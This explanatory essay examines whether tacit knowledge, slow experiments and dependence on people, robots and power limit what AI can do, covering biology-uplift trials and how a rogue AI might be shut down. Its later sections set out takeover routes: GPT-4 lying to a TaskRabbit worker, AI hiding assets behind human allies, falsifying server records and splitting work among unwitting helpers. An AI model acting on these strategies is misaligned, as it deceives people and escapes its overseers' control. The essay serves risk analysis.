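### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Much practical skill is hard to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the curve must be four times as tight at half the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off.

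Written descriptions can also fail to convey technical know-how. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins described how British laboratories tried to copy a new kind of laser. No team succeeded using written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some teams failed even with that help.

Much of the current debate concerns biology, because governments worry that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory and a memory for how things should look and feel. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) adds that researchers make many small decisions at the bench that never appear in a paper's methods section.

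Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) said they judge problems by sight, touch and even smell. One worked where people had debated whether to let AI position organoids (tiny, fragile lab-grown models of organs) under a microscope. The same scientist said that people do some experimental tasks only once, so training a machine to do them isn't worthwhile. This is a good argument against robots that need separate training for every task, but it would be much weaker if robots learned to handle unfamiliar tasks as well as language models now handle unfamiliar games.

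People can also acquire tacit knowledge without an apprenticeship. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly lowered the barrier tacit knowledge poses. Someone who can't follow a written description of a hand movement may be able to copy it from a video.

AI may even help experts explain what they know. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, tested this on teaching. Its 456 participants wrote replies to students after reading an AI's account of what expert teachers do, the experts' own account, or no explanation. But written tutoring already consists of words, so it is probably easier to explain than a skill that depends on touch.

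Machines can have tacit knowledge too. AlphaZero's skill lies in millions of numbers in its neural network, which nobody can turn into a manual. But anyone who has the file containing those numbers can copy the skill exactly, while a master technician may need years to train an apprentice. If one robot learned to handle fragile tissue, every robot of the same design could have the skill that day.

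### Answering questions and doing the work

The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, covers practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which include images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model in the original test answered 43.8 percent correctly, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties averaged 22.1 percent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the experts.

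The virologists' low scores are a good reason not to treat the test as a measure of laboratory skill. People who answer fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly still do successful research. At work they can examine a sample again, ask a colleague or repeat the procedure the next day. Test takers also read in the question that something has gone wrong and what the relevant signs are, whereas someone at a bench has to notice those signs first.

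*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with the physical work. Earlier public trials of this kind had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

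The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that modeled a virology procedure. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written protocol, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the other group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks.

The trial had too few successes to show much about how AI affects the chance of finishing. The results are compatible with anything from AI cutting that chance by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The data on partial progress are more informative. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible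 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI helped far more in a 2026 study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that novices with AI were more than four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Over the eight weeks of the hands-on trial, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits Revill and Jefferson's argument.

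Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a reason for the novices' failure besides a lack of tacit knowledge. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, a US research institute, read the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave wrong advice.

One task began with choosing materials and a method, which the participants could do on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41 percent, succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Counting all 56 put the success rate at 21 percent, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

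Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, since the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful workers. The other 17 people with a workable plan failed, so practical skill seems to have been a serious obstacle as well.

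Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit, though the AI would still be held back by having to work through beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, since they ask more precise questions and can better judge the answers. An AI that could hire an experienced technician would only need to supply the plan.

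### Finding out whether an idea works

Even the most skilled technician can't make a bad plan work, and finding a good one may take many experiments. In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel says that people credit superintelligence with magical powers when they imagine it curing cancer without experiments. He argues that cleverness alone can't solve a problem when there is too little data about it.

This limit is much tighter in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive, whereas checking an answer in mathematics costs almost nothing. A biomedical test may also settle only part of the question.

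Suppose an AI has 1,000 equally promising designs for a device, only one of which works, and each test takes two weeks. Testing one design at a time would take about 19 years on average, however fast the AI thinks. If a simulation first ruled out 900 of the bad designs, the average would fall to about two years. Ten laboratories testing the remaining 100 designs in parallel would reduce it to about 11 weeks.

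The calculation assumes that the simulation never rejects the design that works, which requires knowing the rules that determine whether a design works. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that simulations can predict whether a robot's movements are feasible and whether a process is likely to exceed the limits of its equipment. Engineers understand those limits well, but researchers understand much less about how a new drug will act in a human body, so simulation can't yet replace most drug trials. Extra laboratories also help less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

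An undetected AI could also wait for companies and universities to run experiments for their own reasons, then read the results. But while it waited, people might discover it, improve their defenses or build better AI systems.

Slow testing may also limit how much AI helps human scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI a lot but that it helped less in the laboratory.

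AI also still seems weak at deciding which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next step, and compared each agent's choice with what the laboratory had done. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met only 40.8 percent of the grading criteria on average. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

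These scores probably make AI look worse than it is. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which created the benchmark, and they revised any task that an AI solved too easily. An agent also loses points if it proposes a better experiment than the one the laboratory chose. But the need for hints is a bad sign for an AI that has to act alone, since no one would tell it what it was overlooking.

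*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* distinguishes between choosing an experiment from a list and inventing one. Adam, an early robot scientist, could choose among experiments of one type, but people had specified its possible actions and measurements in advance. By 2023, Coscientist, a system built on a language model, could plan chemical reactions, read equipment manuals, write code to control robots and run experiments, though it still needed a laboratory that people had built.

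### Robots and hired help

People also control power stations, data centers and armies. titotal points out that a rogue AI discovered early would still depend on humans for electricity and servers. It could affect the physical world only through computer networks, robots, or people who worked for it.

Networks are probably the easiest way for an AI to carry out an idea at present. Claude models have already broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, without a body. Through a network connection, an AI can get money, information and control of any machinery that people have put online, but it can't replace a burned-out transformer at a power station.

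Robots could do some of that work, but there are few of them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use in 2024, fewer than one for every 700 workers in the world. Most stand in factories and repeat a few movements, so an AI that controlled them would not gain a general-purpose workforce. Even advanced automated laboratories need human help. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories that run day and night while people deal with the faults.

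An AI that hired people would gain the use of their hands, experience and tacit knowledge. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. In 2026 the Gemini agent that ran a café in Stockholm wrote its own job advertisements. An AI can clearly pay someone to do a small job, but neither case shows that it could secretly recruit a workforce, because people set up both experiments.

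In Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers larger schemes in which an AI could give human allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. The authorities would find the AI's base hard to detect because it would officially belong to people. AI systems might also take over a company's servers while falsifying records to show them doing their assigned work.

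An accomplice might expose the AI's plan. If each accomplice independently had a 5 percent chance of going to the police, a plan with five accomplices would have a 77 percent chance of staying secret, but a plan with 50 would have only an 8 percent chance. An AI could reduce this risk by splitting the work into ordinary jobs, so that most workers never learned what they were helping to build. But it would then have to plan each job well enough that people could do it without knowing its purpose.

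### Whether an AI could do without people

In a 2025 study led by Michael Vermeer, a group at RAND examined how far an AI could get if it tried to kill everyone. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the group hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

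The group concluded that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive. It considered extinction by engineered pandemics plausible but very difficult because isolated communities would be hard to reach. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors. The group also thought a few hundred million tons of certain industrial gases could make Earth too hot to live on. To produce that much, an AI would need to control a large chemical industry and hide its purpose from international monitors.

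Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. Inventiveness might help with all of these, but it would not by itself provide factories or willing helpers.

Extinction is a much higher standard than defeat, however, since an AI could win a war against humanity and leave millions of people alive. The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that an AI already in control could order some people to kill others and would have no reason to hurry. If that is right, it could keep using human workers until it had machines to replace them. This answers the point about surviving without people only for an AI that has already won, because an AI that is still fighting can't count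 on people to obey it.

### Shutting down a rogue AI

Optimists suggest cutting an AI's power more often than any other countermeasure. This avoids the contest, since the AI can't act without a running computer. It works best when people know where the AI is and act before it can copy itself elsewhere.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if it missed that opportunity. He assumes that the AI has spread or will soon spread around the world, threatens humanity, and can survive without human maintenance. He examines three drastic responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and without other countries' agreement.

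| Response | Main obstacle | Cost to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics | Buildings may protect the AI's computers | Severe damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Data can travel by many other routes | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and the military |
| Releasing AI tools to fight the rogue AI | The tools may be too weak | The tools might also escape control |

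A nuclear explosion in space would produce an electromagnetic pulse that would cause high voltages in wires on the ground. Vermeer estimates that the pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the continental United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse by a factor of ten. The attack might therefore wreck the power grid but leave the computers in a well-built data center intact. Losing the grid would hurt the AI unless it had its own electricity, but it would also cripple the humans who had to hunt it down.

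Shutting down the internet might also harm people more than the AI. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 organizations that run them have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to shut the servers down. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, which few people know.

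Physical disconnection would be harder for the AI to avoid. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect, along with important undersea cables, could interrupt most internet traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, coordinating the search without the internet.

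The third response would use AI against AI. One type of tool would copy itself onto the computers that the rogue AI was using and consume their processing power. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. This second tool could run in large data centers, while the rogue AI might have to run on scattered stolen computers. The extra resources could make up for a difference in skill, as extra pieces can for a weaker chess player. But Vermeer warns that the restrictions needed to control this tool might also make it too weak to win. He still considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two responses.

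His pessimism applies mainly to a late response. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, and says they would probably be better when people can identify the targets. He also expects countries to have better options if they plan together before a crisis.

AI researcher David Krueger describes a scenario exercise that illustrates the problem of acting late. He took part in it in Washington with AI experts and current or former government officials. When the imaginary AI openly turned against its creators, the participants had every server in the world unplugged. Doing this thoroughly took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The participants concluded that they had lost.

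This ending was the players' judgment about what a hidden superintelligence could do, so it isn't evidence that such an AI would have won. A few computers might have run only a few copies of the AI, which would still have needed electricity and, eventually, people or robots. But the exercise shows how a shutdown can weaken the defenders, since theirs also switched off every other AI that might have helped them find or fight the one that remained.

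People may also lose time because they don't know who is attacking. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a worldwide cyberattack. They didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, set a week later. The participants said that finding the source of the attack was a central need. A government that suspected a foreign rival would have little reason to unplug its own data centers, and might want to keep its AI systems running for defense.

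### How automation changes the balance

All of these responses become harder as people hand more work to AI. Karnofsky expects companies to run huge numbers of AI systems because it is profitable, and eventually to let them operate many robots and weapons. An AI would then not need to build an industry in secret. Shutting it down would also stop the factories, deliveries and power plants that people depended on.

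In a newspaper column, Krueger argues that humanity must not wait until AI systems are self-sufficient as well as autonomous. An autonomous AI can choose its own actions but may still depend on people for power and spare parts. A self-sufficient one could maintain its own power supply, repair its robots and make new computers. As long as an AI needed people for even one essential part, they could refuse to supply that part.

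Refusing to make replacement computer parts for an AI might take a long time to work. Suppose 2 percent of its computers failed each month and it could not replace any of them. After almost three years, half would still work, provided it had electricity. It could use that time to learn how to make the missing part, or to find people willing to make it. A shortage of electricity would stop it much sooner, so control of power stations probably gives people more leverage than control of computer factories.

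Automation could also reduce what people can do for themselves. Operators who run a power station every day know which alarms they can ignore and what a failing pump sounds like. If machines ran the station for thirty years, most of those operators would have retired, and their successors would have little practice at running it by hand. The manuals would still be there, but written instructions may not be enough, as the laboratories that tried to copy the laser discovered.
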